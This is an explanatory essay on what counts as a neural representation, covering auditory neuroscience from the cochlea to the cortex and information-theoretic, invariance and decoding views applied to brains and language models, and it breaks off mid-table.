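# What counts as a neural representation of a stimulus, in brains and in artificial networks

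## How a sound becomes a signal that no longer resembles it

A neural representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something else, such as a face, a place or the pitch of a voice. Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers routinely record from a nerve, a patch of cortex or one stage of a trained network, find that the activity varies with what they showed or played, and conclude that it represents that thing. There is no agreed test for when this conclusion is right. The activity seldom resembles its cause, so resemblance cannot be the test, and researchers and philosophers have proposed several other requirements instead.

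Hearing makes the problem easy to see. Along the first part of the path from the ear to the cortex, the activity resembles the sound closely enough that people have listened to it. Further along, most of that resemblance is lost, though we still hear the sound.

### From pressure wave to spikes

A sound is a wave of pressure in the air. It moves the eardrum, and the small bones of the middle ear pass the movement to the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube. The basilar membrane runs along the tube and varies in width and thickness, so high and low frequencies shake different places on it. Hair cells sit on the membrane. As it moves, the fine bristles on top of each cell bend, which opens and closes channels that let electric current through. Up to this point the signal is graded, meaning that a harder push gives a larger current.

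Hair cells release a chemical transmitter onto the fibres of the auditory nerve, which respond with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. Because the spikes are so alike, a fibre can vary only in when and how often it fires. From the nerve, the main route runs through the cochlear nucleus and the superior olive in the brainstem, the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and a part of the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex. *Evolving perspectives on the sources of the frequency-following response* (Coffey, Nicol and colleagues, 2019) describes how neurons all along this route phase-lock, which means they tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle of the sound. A hum at 200 cycles per second (200 Hz) then produces bunches of spikes 200 times a second. The fastest rate that neurons can follow in this way falls from each stage of the route to the next.

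Recorded activity of this kind, from one neuron or many, is a *neural response*. A response recorded from many neurons together is a *population response*. An experiment on a cat in 1929 suggested that a population of neurons can do things that its individual members cannot.

### The cat and the telephone

Ernest Glen Wever and Charles Bray, two psychologists at Princeton, sedated a cat, opened its skull and attached an electrode to its auditory nerve. A wire ran from the electrode through an amplifier to a telephone receiver in a soundproof room 50 or 60 feet away. In Kim's version for Princeton's university archives, Bray spoke into the cat's ear while Wever listened at the receiver. Wever heard Bray's voice, and the pitch at the receiver rose when the pitch at the ear did.

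This conflicted with the accepted theory that a sensory nerve's firing frequency followed the intensity of the stimulus, so that a louder sound should have come through at a higher pitch. Rutherford's nineteenth-century "telephone theory" of hearing was a precedent, and *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* counts it among the ancestors of modern temporal codes, in which the timing of spikes carries the information. But Wever and Bray had found frequencies above 4,000 per second, faster than anyone had recorded in a nerve. According to Acoustics Today, they suggested that slower fibres could produce these frequencies together by firing in volleys. If each fibre fires on only some cycles, and different fibres fire on different ones, the nerve as a whole can follow a sound whose frequency is too high for any single fibre.

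They also ran controls, and the receiver went silent both when the electrode was on other tissue and when they restricted the blood supply to the cat's head. These controls checked for a fault in the apparatus, but they could not rule out a second living source close to the nerve. Within a few years other physiologists traced the signal to such a source, the hair cells of the cochlea. Currents from the hair cells set up a voltage outside the cells, the *cochlear microphonic*, which copies the waveform of the sound and spreads into the surrounding tissue. *Modelling Cochlear Mechanics* calls it a by-product of the cochlea's activity.

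*Techniques for Obtaining High-quality Recordings in Electrocochleography* reports that a recording of this type picks up mainly the outer hair cells for tones above about 2,000 Hz, but a mix of hair-cell current and phase-locked nerve firing at 500 Hz. Much of what Wever heard therefore came from the ear itself, though the nerve may have contributed some of it. The volley idea lasted longer than the evidence for it because nerve fibres do phase-lock.

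A voltage can reproduce speech without being the signal that represents it to the brain. The microphonic arises almost entirely from the outer hair cells, while the inner hair cells drive nearly all the fibres that carry sound to the brain. The microphonic can even be present when the nerve shows no sign of responding. *Ups and Downs in 75 Years of Electrocochleography* (Eggermont, 2017), a history of such recordings, describes measurements from 202 children's ears in which clicks at 120 decibels produced no detectable burst of spikes in the nerve. Every one of those ears still produced a microphonic, though it was weaker than normal (about 7.5 microvolts on average, against 29) and needed louder sounds.

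### Listening to the brainstem

People can now hear a replay from further up the pathway without surgery. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the frequency-following response, a voltage that tracks the cycles of a sound. It is weak compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers play the same sound many times and average the recordings. Averaging reduces activity unrelated to the sound by the square root of the number of repetitions, or a factor of about 32 for 1,000 repetitions.

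In 1995 Gary Galbraith and colleagues recorded this response to spoken words and converted the recordings back into sound. Listeners with normal hearing identified the words more often than chance. Bidelman (2015), in *Multichannel recordings of the human brainstem frequency-following response*, treats the intelligibility of the replayed speech as a sign of the response's fidelity. The result is more modest than the one from the cat, because identifying words more often than chance is much easier than following a conversation. The recordings were also averaged over many repetitions of each word, which a listener doesn't need in order to understand it.

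The source of the response is also less certain than the usual label "brainstem response" suggests. Bidelman's recordings from 64 electrodes pointed to the midbrain. Blocking the inferior colliculus abolishes or greatly weakens the response, but as Coffey and colleagues point out, that cannot exclude the thalamus or the cortex, since their input passes through the colliculus. They think the scalp signal mixes several sources, from the nerve up to the cortex, in proportions that depend on the sound and on where the electrodes are placed. Recordings from inside the skull, described in Neuroscience News' *Monkeys, Guinea Pigs and Native English Speakers Have Very Similar Brain Responses*, have confirmed a contribution from auditory cortex. But the response includes locking above 1,000 Hz, and Bidelman puts the limit in cortex at roughly 100 Hz, so the fine detail in a replayed word probably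 comes from below the cortex.

### What happens in the cortex

To see how the locking is lost, Gao and Wehr (2015) played trains of clicks to awake rats, with gaps of 4 to 256 milliseconds between clicks, and recorded from inside 54 neurons in the auditory cortex (*A Coding Transformation for Temporally Structured Sounds within Auditory Cortical Neurons*). These recordings show both a neuron's spikes and its membrane voltage, which reflects input from other neurons.

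To measure locking, Gao and Wehr used a quantity called vector strength. Each spike gets an angle, θ = 2πt/T, where T is the gap between clicks and t is the time since the last click. The vector strength of n spikes is then the length of their average arrow:

r = |(1/n) Σ exp(iθₖ)|

Vector strength is 1 if every spike falls at the same point in the cycle and near 0 if the spikes are spread evenly across the cycle.

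Fifteen of the 54 neurons fired more as the clicks came faster, but at short gaps their spikes showed no significant locking to the clicks. At those gaps, the cells encoded click speed in how much they fired rather than when, which physiologists call a rate code. The membrane voltage of the same cells still followed the clicks at 250 per second and, in four neurons that Gao and Wehr tested further, at 500. This showed up as ripples of less than a millivolt on top of a steady rise of 10 to 20 millivolts. From a simulation, Gao and Wehr estimated that between 38% and 82% of the inputs to such a cell must be locked to the sound. The higher figure assumes the timing jitter that others had measured in the thalamus. Part of the change of code therefore happens within single cells, which receive input timed to the clicks but fire without that timing.

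In the proposed mechanism, inhibition reaches these cells about 2 milliseconds after excitation. This lag is negligible when clicks are 256 milliseconds apart, but it is half a cycle when they are 4 milliseconds apart, so excitation and inhibition alternate, the voltage swings more sharply, and the cell fires more. In the simulation, the spike count rose more than eightfold before the spikes became significantly locked to the clicks.

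It would be wrong to say that the cortex simply stops following sounds. Thirteen of the rat neurons locked their responses to slow clicks. In awake cats, *High Spectral and Temporal Acuity in Primary Auditory Cortex of Awake Cats* gives 72 of 150 click-responsive units that locked, half of them to no more than about 30 clicks per second, and nine to 80 or more. In monkeys, *Hierarchical Temporal Processing in the Primate Thalamocortical System* found that locking vanished only when the clicks came faster than about 333 per second. Firing that follows tens of events per second can track the rhythm of syllables. Speech, however, also depends on frequencies of hundreds and thousands of cycles per second, and a loudspeaker wired to cells like the fifteen in the rats would produce an irregular crackle, denser for some sounds than for others. That is an inference from the limits on locking; none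 of these experimenters tried the replay. If it is right, the telephone trick fails at the cortex, in a listener who hears the word perfectly well. (Researchers have reconstructed speech from cortical recordings, but only with procedures that they first fitted to the data.)

As signals travel from the ear to the cortex, which neurons fire largely takes over from timing in distinguishing sounds. Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, played 140 sounds to awake mice while recording from the inferior colliculus, the thalamus and the cortex, and added a simulated auditory nerve. They tried to identify each sound from the population response, once with the timing of the activity and once with only each neuron's average level. Identification worked about equally well in the colliculus and the cortex when timing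 was included, but much better in the cortex when it was removed. The average activity patterns for a rising pitch sweep and the same sweep played backwards had a correlation above 0.9 in the stages before the cortex and 0.74 in the cortex, because many cortical neurons responded to one direction and not the other. Timing still carried information in the cortex, at least at the scale of hundreds of milliseconds that these recordings could resolve.

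A similar change appears in artificial networks. These networks compute in *layers*, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*. Bagur and colleagues trained networks to sort sounds by frequency, intensity and type of modulation. After training, but not before, different time-varying sounds activated different sets of units in the deep layers, even when the network's design kept the time dimension at full length. This did not happen in networks trained only to compress and clean up sounds.

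Resemblance is not enough for representation, because the microphonic, at the start of the auditory pathway, resembles the sound but is a side effect. Nor is resemblance necessary, because the rate-coding cells in the cortex belong to a system that hears the sound, even though their activity does not resemble it.

### Vehicles, contents and two kinds of invariance

The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal state or pattern that does the representing, such as a set of firing rates. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as a pitch. The two need not share properties. For example, the vehicle for a loud sound need not be loud, or even large.

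A *feature* is a property of the stimulus or of the world, not of the activity inside the brain or network. The word spoken and the speaker's pitch are both features. Which features matter depends on the question. In a study of word recognition, loudness is a *nuisance variable*, a property that varies but is irrelevant to the feature being studied. The word would be a nuisance variable in a study of loudness.

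The identification procedure that Bagur and colleagues fitted to their recordings is a *decoder*, which estimates a feature from a neural response or an activation. Researchers usually call a decoder a *probe* when they apply it to an artificial network. A feature is *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the recorded activities is enough to recover it. A decoder's score means little without a *chance baseline*, the score it reaches when there is no real relation to find. Researchers estimate this baseline by shuffling the data or by using an untrained network.

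Decoding only observes internal states, whereas an *intervention* changes one directly, with the stimulus held fixed, to see what changes downstream. Bagur and colleagues intervened with light instead of sound, using mice whose cortical neurons fire when illuminated. They rewarded the mice for telling one pattern of light on the auditory cortex from another. When the patterns lit different places, the mice reached 70% accuracy after about 700 trials on average. When the patterns lit the same two places in opposite orders, no mouse had learned the task after 2,500 trials, although a decoder with access to timing easily separated the recorded responses.

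Writers use "invariant" for two different things. The first is an *invariant response*, which stays the same for a given value of the feature when a nuisance variable changes. If r(f, n) is the response to feature f at nuisance value n, the response is invariant when r(f, n) = r(f, n′) for every pair of nuisance values n and n′. For example, a neuron that fires 20 times a second to the word "bat", whether someone whispers or shouts it, meets this condition for loudness.

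The other is *preserved structure*, meaning relations among stimuli that also hold among the responses, whatever form the responses take. Suppose two neurons respond to a low, a middle and a high tone with firing rates of (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). The response to the middle tone lies halfway between the others. If the neurons swap roles, the rates become (0, 10), (0, 20) and (0, 30). Such a map from one set of response patterns to another is a *recoding*. Both neurons now respond differently to every tone, but the response to the middle tone still lies halfway between the others. Conversely, a response that is perfectly invariant to loudness preserves no relation between quiet and loud sounds.

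### What researchers mean by "represents"

People can use precise terms without agreeing on when they apply. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested for agreement with a survey that 736 people completed, and analysed the answers of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who passed their checks. Each participant read four short stories about an experiment in which part of the brain responded to pictures, such as faces. On a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), they then rated six descriptions of the brain activity: that it represented the stimulus, carried information about it, responded to it, processed it, identified it, and was about it.

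Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information". For "represents", their average answer in the first story was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two groups. Yet a very large majority in all three disciplines said yes when Favela and Machery asked them directly whether cognition involves representations.

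The stories also varied whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area, which made little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the response was to faces alone than when it was to both faces and houses, but the effect among neuroscientists was not statistically significant. Evidence that a wider network used the response had no detectable effect on willingness to use the word. In the last story, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, and neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation. Philosophers were less unwilling, which fits the view most of them hold that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. By that standard, smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because it can't misrepresent fire the way an inaccurate map misrepresents a coastline.

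Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the scientists' concept of representation is imprecise. A more charitable reading is that careful scientists answered "neither" because a short story about one brain area leaves out the evidence that would decide the case. But the story about the wider network supplied some of the evidence that many philosophers ask for, and the ratings of "represents" did not detectably change. These researchers either do not think use matters or have no settled view of what matters.

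The literature offers five main answers to what counts as a neural representation. The most permissive is that a neural response represents whatever a decoder can recover from it. A stricter view is that the response must be invariant, staying the same for a given feature while nuisance variables change. A third view is that a set of responses represents a set of stimuli when the relations among the stimuli are preserved among the responses. Many philosophers and some neuroscientists say that a state represents something only if the rest of the system uses that state in dealing with the thing. The most sceptical view is that neural codes exist only for the observer, who can see both the stimulus and the response, since the brain has only the response.

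## The view that a signal represents what can be recovered from it

On the information view, a neural response represents a feature if knowing the response lets someone estimate the feature better than they could without it. The rats' rate-coding cells represent the click rate on this view because counting their spikes is enough to estimate it.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) places this view at the first of three levels on which researchers think about representation. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format that the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the information, so that the state causally affects what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues think that different research projects need different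 levels, so they do not rank the levels by correctness.

Machine learning researchers commonly count any function of the input that isn't constant as a representation of the input. Neuroscientists often use this standard too when they show that a response correlates with a stimulus, though many of them take "represents" to imply that other parts of the brain use the information.

The view has several advantages. It doesn't require a signal to resemble what it represents, so it is compatible with the change of code between ear and cortex. It turns a question about meaning into a statistical one that researchers can answer from a recording, using the same calculation for a neuron as for a layer of an artificial network. It also lets researchers compare representations without first settling what the word means. For example, they can test whether a layer keeps everything relevant to a task and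 drops the rest. A layer that fails this test is still a representation, though a poor one. And if a response carries no information about a thing in front of the animal, it is hard to see why anyone would call it a representation of that thing.

### Entropy, sensitivity and specificity

The measurements come from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 for communications engineers. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. If a variable x takes the value xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), its entropy in bits is

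H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. *Mutual information* is the difference that knowing y makes:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Mutual information is zero when the stimulus and the response are independent. It is also symmetric, so the response carries as much information about the stimulus as the stimulus does about the response.

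A number of bits means little by itself, since 1 bit is everything there is to know about a coin toss and almost nothing about a sentence. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, therefore divide the mutual information between a feature s and a neural response r in two ways:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

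Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. At 1, one can infer the feature from the response without error. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for, and at 1 one can predict the response from the feature. (In medical testing the same two words mean something else, the rates at which a test gets positive and negative cases right.)

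Suppose an experimenter plays four tones equally often, and a unit fires for the upper two and stays silent for the lower two. The tone has an entropy of 2 bits and the response has 1. Either response leaves two equally likely tones, so H(s|r) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1/2 = 0.5 and specificity is 1/1 = 1. The response provides half the information needed to identify the tone, and it varies only with the tone. Now suppose that half the time, at random, the unit also produces a stray spike after the tone has ended. There are now four equally likely response patterns, so H(r) rises to 2 bits. The mutual information is still 1 bit, so specificity drops to 0.5 and sensitivity stays at 0.5.

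If the unit instead fires for the lower tones and not the upper ones, neither value changes. The same is true for any recoding g that gives each response its own distinct pattern. The pattern g(r) occurs as often as r did, so H(g(r)) = H(r). Anyone who knows g(r) can work out r, so H(s|g(r)) = H(s|r), and the mutual information does not change.

It doesn't matter how violent the scrambling is. If a neuron fires at 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second for four tones from low to high, and a recoding turns these rates into 30, 10, 40 and 20, both sensitivity and specificity are 1 before and after. The firing rate no longer rises with pitch, but on the information view the neuron represents pitch just as well. (This is for responses that take separate values. For continuous responses there is no simple counterpart to H(r), as Pohl and colleagues point out, and specificity then depends on how finely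 the researcher divides the responses into bins.)

Researchers don't know the true probabilities for real recordings, so they usually estimate sensitivity from a decoder's performance. This gives only a lower bound, because a decoder may do badly if it had too little data or is too simple for the relation between response and feature. For the same reason, even if a decoder recovers pitch better than loudness, the response may not be more sensitive to pitch, since the decoder's performance may underestimate the sensitivity to loudness.

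### Speech recovered from human cortex

In *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, Pasley, David and colleagues (2012) recorded from grids of electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe in 15 patients having surgery for epilepsy or brain tumours, as the patients listened to words or sentences. They used a linear decoder to estimate the sound's spectrogram (its energy at each frequency over time) from the strength of the fast electrical activity (70 to 150 Hz) at each electrode.

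On speech that the decoder had not seen, the correlation between the reconstructed and real spectrograms averaged 0.28. It depended heavily on the electrodes, averaging 0.19 in six patients with five or fewer electrodes that responded to speech and 0.43 in four patients with dense grids, where 37 electrodes responded on average. Pasley and colleagues estimated chance by shuffling the reconstructions 1,000 times, and the correlation exceeded chance in all 15 patients. For one patient with a dense grid, a simple speech recogniser ranked 47 candidate words by their similarity to each reconstruction. The correct word had a median rank of 0.89, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance, or 0.76 when the reconstruction used a single hearing of the word. The reconstructions were not clearly intelligible when played as sound.

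The experiment also shows why a decoder's failure is weak evidence that a signal lacks the information. The spectrogram decoder recovered nothing significant about fluctuations in loudness faster than 8 per second. Pasley and colleagues then fitted a linear decoder to a different description of the same sounds, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each speed instead of each rise and fall. Accuracy for the faster fluctuations improved significantly. The recordings had carried this information in the amount of activity rather than its timing, much as the rats' rate-coding cells did.

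In *High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reconstructed intelligible speech. Nine epilepsy patients with dense electrode grids each listened to about 20 minutes of English sentences. Li and colleagues trained two decoders for each patient. An acoustic decoder drove a network that generates sound, and a linguistic decoder produced words for a text-to-speech system. A voice-cloning system then spoke the linguistic decoder's words in the acoustic decoder's voice. When automatic speech recognition transcribed the result, the word error rate was 18.9% on average and 12.1% for the best patient. The acoustic decoder's output alone had an error rate of 74.6%, and the linguistic decoder's 17.7%.

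Large speech networks can produce fluent English from very little input, and a reviewer wanted more evidence that the neural signals were responsible for the performance. When Li and colleagues replaced half of a recording with random noise, the acoustic reconstruction got worse in that half. This shows that the acoustic decoder depends on the brain data, but the intelligibility comes almost entirely from the linguistic decoder. Li and colleagues think the text-to-speech system corrects some errors by favouring probable words and standard pronunciations.

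A system with a model of English starts with a lower entropy H(s) over possible sentences, so it needs fewer bits from the cortex to identify one. An intelligible reconstruction is good evidence that the recording had enough information to distinguish the sentence from likely alternatives, but much weaker evidence that the recording contained the clear consonants heard in the reconstruction.

### Language models, where almost everything is recoverable

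The whole input to a language model can almost always be recovered from its activations, whereas recovering a sentence from the cortex takes surgery and a good decoder, and some of it still comes out wrong. A language model takes in a text, or *prompt*, as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most current models are *transformers*, whose layers repeatedly combine information from different positions in the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final activation at the last token, even though several of the operations inside a layer can send different inputs to the same output.

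The proof treats the activation r(x;θ) as a function of the prompt x and the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For two different prompts x and x′, let

h(θ) = ‖r(x;θ) − r(x′;θ)‖²

The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. The components of a standard transformer are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in such a set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h isn't zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. A model with random starting parameters therefore avoids the collision. Training doesn't reintroduce it, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of parameter space with volume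 to a set without any. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

One can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors, and the theorem does not cover models whose parameters have been rounded to a few values to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions directly. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions among these pairs or in rounded models.

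They also recovered the text from the activations. Given the activations at every position in one layer, their algorithm works through the text from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the activation at that position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that recovery always has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's next-token probabilities, so even the output almost surely identifies the prompt.

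The information view runs into a problem when each prompt produces a different activation. The activation then identifies the prompt, and with it any feature f that the prompt determines, such as its language, its number of vowels, or whether its fourth word is longer than its ninth. So H(f|r) = 0 and sensitivity is 1. Each activation occurs exactly as often as its prompt, so H(r) = H(x) and specificity is H(f)/H(x). Neither value depends on the network, so the claim that a model represents a prompt's language, in this sense, gives little information about the model. Both values are the same for a good model, a bad one, and an untrained one with random parameters.

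Brains avoid this problem because they are noisy. The same tone produces a somewhat different response each time, and responses to different tones overlap, so it takes an experiment to find out how much is recoverable. A defender of the view could add noise to the artificial network too, and ask what could be recovered from an activation after disturbing it by a given amount. (The recovery algorithm tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the activations of rival tokens.) Or the defender could ask what a given type of decoder could recover. Both questions are sensible, and their answers differ between networks. But the answer to the first depends on the distances between activations, which scrambling changes. The second makes the format of the activations matter, so a defender who asks it has moved to Level 2.

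### Processing, heart rates and mistakes

Information also makes a poor guide to what the later stages of a brain or network are for. If a response r₂ depends on the feature s only through an earlier response r₁, then

I(s;r₂) ≤ I(s;r₁)

This is the *data processing inequality*. One can split the information that both responses together carry about s in two ways:

I(s;r₁) + I(s;r₂|r₁) = I(s;r₂) + I(s;r₁|r₂)

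The second term on the left is zero, because r₂ adds no information about the stimulus beyond what r₁ carries, and the last term on the right can't be negative. So the visual cortex has no more information than the retina about whose face is in view. If representing a stimulus only meant carrying information about it, it would be hard to say what the cortex contributes.

Pohl and colleagues answer that later stages gain in specificity. Suppose one neuron fires at a different rate for each of the four tones and drives a second neuron that fires only for the upper two. For the feature "upper or lower", both neurons have a sensitivity of 1, but specificity rises from 0.5 in the first to 1 in the second, because the second neuron's response carries no other information about the tone. Similarly, populations in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, are highly specific to object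 category, although sophisticated decoders can already recover the category from early visual areas.

This answer works for systems that discard information, but it does not help with a language model that keeps the whole prompt, where specificity stays at H(f)/H(x) from layer to layer. Baker and colleagues answer instead that processing can increase the amount of *usable* information even though the total cannot grow. This fits the recordings by Bagur and colleagues, in which sounds were easier to identify from average activity in the cortex than in the midbrain. However, this answer relies on usability, which belongs to Level 2.

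Critics also object that the view counts far too many things as representations. Baker and colleagues note that at Level 1 a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Because mutual information is symmetric, the view also implies that causes represent their effects.

The view rules out more false cases than these examples suggest. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones are not. A response that depends only on colour would then appear sensitive to ripeness. The remedy is to use apples that can be ripe while green, and to calculate sensitivity with the colour n held fixed, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), which is zero for such a response.

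But heart rate would pass this test. Its specificity to excitement is low, because climbing stairs raises it too, but it does vary with excitement among people sitting still. A defender of the view can only accept that heart rates count as representations. This is no problem for someone who studies the statistics of a network's layers, but someone who hopes representation will explain what brains do and hearts don't needs a narrower concept. Pohl and colleagues look for four kinds of evidence: sensitivity and specificity, which concern information, and also invariance and use.

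Finally, a state that merely correlates with the world cannot misrepresent it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. Flipping is a one-to-one recoding, so the visual system carries as much information as before, and Level 1 gives no reason to say that it misrepresents where the object is. A defender might treat errors as exceptions to a strong correlation, which Pohl and colleagues allow for. In their example, a novice often mistakes other trees for beeches, yet species may still be the feature to which the novice's response is most sensitive.

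However, another feature may fit the unit's responses better. Suppose a unit fires for faces and also for electrical outlets, which can look like faces, and an experimenter shows it 50 faces, 40 houses and 10 outlets. Its sensitivity is 0.61 and its specificity 0.63 for the feature "face", but both are 1 for the feature "face or outlet". The description under which the unit never makes a mistake scores higher, so a defender of the view who wants to call its response to an outlet an error needs a reason other than these scores.

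## The view that a representation must ignore irrelevant change

Baker and colleagues look for that reason in the animal's goals. Recognising other members of its species matters far more to an animal than recognising electrical outlets. If the unit's task is to pick out faces, its response to an outlet is an error. Goals also determine which properties of a stimulus are nuisance variables.

A stricter view holds that a neural response represents a feature only if a simple reader could extract the feature from it and would keep working when irrelevant variables, such as pose and lighting, changed. The retina carries at least as much information about a face as the cortex does, but DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that the information is badly formatted there. A cell that added up retinal signals with fixed weights might tell two people apart in one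 pose and one light, then fail when either of them turned their head. The same kind of cell could keep telling them apart if it read from late areas of the visual system, so on this view the cortex produces a representation of identity that the retina lacks.

Invariance also reduces the number of examples needed for learning. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) gave a simple classifier the raw pixels of computer-generated cars and aeroplanes. When every object had the same position, size, lighting and viewpoint, the classifier performed well with one labelled example of each class. The task was much harder when all of these varied. A brain that removed such variation first could learn a new object from a glimpse or two, as people and monkeys do.

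### Scoring invariance

Pohl and colleagues turn the requirement into a number. For a feature s, a nuisance variable n and a response r,

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

H(r|s) is the variability left in the response once the feature is fixed, and I(n;r|s) is the part of that variability that the nuisance variable explains. A score of 1 means that the nuisance variable explains none of the remaining variability. Holding s fixed is essential. If ripe apples tend to be red, for example, any response to ripeness will also carry some information about colour, and this shouldn't lower the response's score.

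Suppose that an apple's ripeness s, its colour n and some internal noise e are independent fair coin flips, each with 1 bit of entropy. The responses (s, n) and (s, e) both determine ripeness completely and have 2 bits of entropy, so each has a sensitivity of 1/1 = 1 and a specificity of 1/2 = 0.5. With ripeness fixed, each response has 1 bit of variability left. Colour explains all of it in (s, n), which scores 1 − 1/1 = 0, and none of it in (s, e), which scores 1 − 0/1 = 1.

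A third response, "s XOR n", fires when the apple is ripe or red but not both.

| Response | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to colour | Sensitivity with colour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, n) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (s, e) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| s XOR n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The XOR response alone carries no information about ripeness, since it occurs for half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones. Someone who also knows an apple's colour can use the response to tell whether the apple is ripe. Sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed, the test that distinguished a colour detector from a ripeness detector, therefore can't show that ripeness can be read from a response without knowing the colour.

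The invariance score is undefined for a noiseless response that encodes only ripeness, which is surely the ideal case, because there is no leftover variability and the score becomes 1 − 0/0. Noise also raises the score, even when the response depends on colour just as much. If a response encodes ripeness, colour and one random coin flip, colour explains 1 of the 2 leftover bits and the score is 0.5. With nine coin flips, colour explains 1 of 10 leftover bits and the score is 0.9.

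The score also does not depend on format. If one neuron encodes s XOR n and another encodes n, the pair is a one-to-one recoding of (s, n), so sensitivity, specificity and invariance all stay the same. A reader of (s, n) can recover ripeness by giving the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, but no weights work for the recoded pair. Ripe apples now produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), and unripe ones (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a weighted sum with a threshold classifies at most three of the four correctly. The pair (s, n) scores zero for invariance, yet a reader can recover ripeness from it perfectly whatever the value of n. Requiring the response itself to be invariant is therefore different from requiring that something simple could extract an invariant answer from it, and the evidence from visual cortex mostly bears on the second requirement.

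### How to compute something that does not change

Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, asked how a net of neurons could give the same output for every version of a figure, such as a square at any size or a chord at any pitch. Let φ be the pattern of excitation and let G be a set of N transformations, such as all shifts along a strip, that contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each. Apply every transformation T to the pattern, compute some number f from each result, and take the average:

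a = (1/N) Σ f(Tφ)

If the input is shifted, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so a stays the same. Pitts and McCulloch applied this to the auditory cortex, where position along a strip corresponds to pitch and every octave covers the same distance. Playing a chord higher shifts its pattern along the strip, so an average over all shifts depends only on the chord, not on how high it is played. They proposed that layers of cortex hold the shifted copies and that the brain's alpha rhythm sweeps through the layers one at a time. The averaging argument doesn't depend on this anatomy, which was guesswork.

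They also saw that the output need not look like the figure. In one of their illustrations, a layer that responds only to corners adds up its activity while the image of a square shrinks and grows. The corners trace four spokes, and this cross would be the net's pattern for a square of any size.

Physiologists found a plausible part of such a mechanism in the primary visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells, which respond to an edge of a certain orientation at a certain place. They also described complex cells, which respond best to a certain orientation too, but keep responding when the edge shifts slightly or its bright and dark sides are swapped. They conjectured that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes two mathematical versions of this pooling, one by Adelson and Bergen that adds the squares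 of the simple cells' outputs and one by Riesenhuber and Poggio that takes the largest output. Models of this sort predict complex cells' responses to simple stimuli reasonably well.

A four-pixel example shows what pooling keeps and discards. The two images are (3,1,0,0) and (3,0,1,0). A shift moves every pixel one place to the right and returns the last pixel to the front. A simple cell compares the image with a template by multiplying matching pixels and adding the products. A pooled unit does this with the template in all four positions and keeps the largest sum.

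| Image | Matches with (1,0,0,0) | Maximum | Matches with (1,1,0,0) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,0,0) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 4, 1, 0, 3 | 4 |
| (3,0,1,0) | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 3 |

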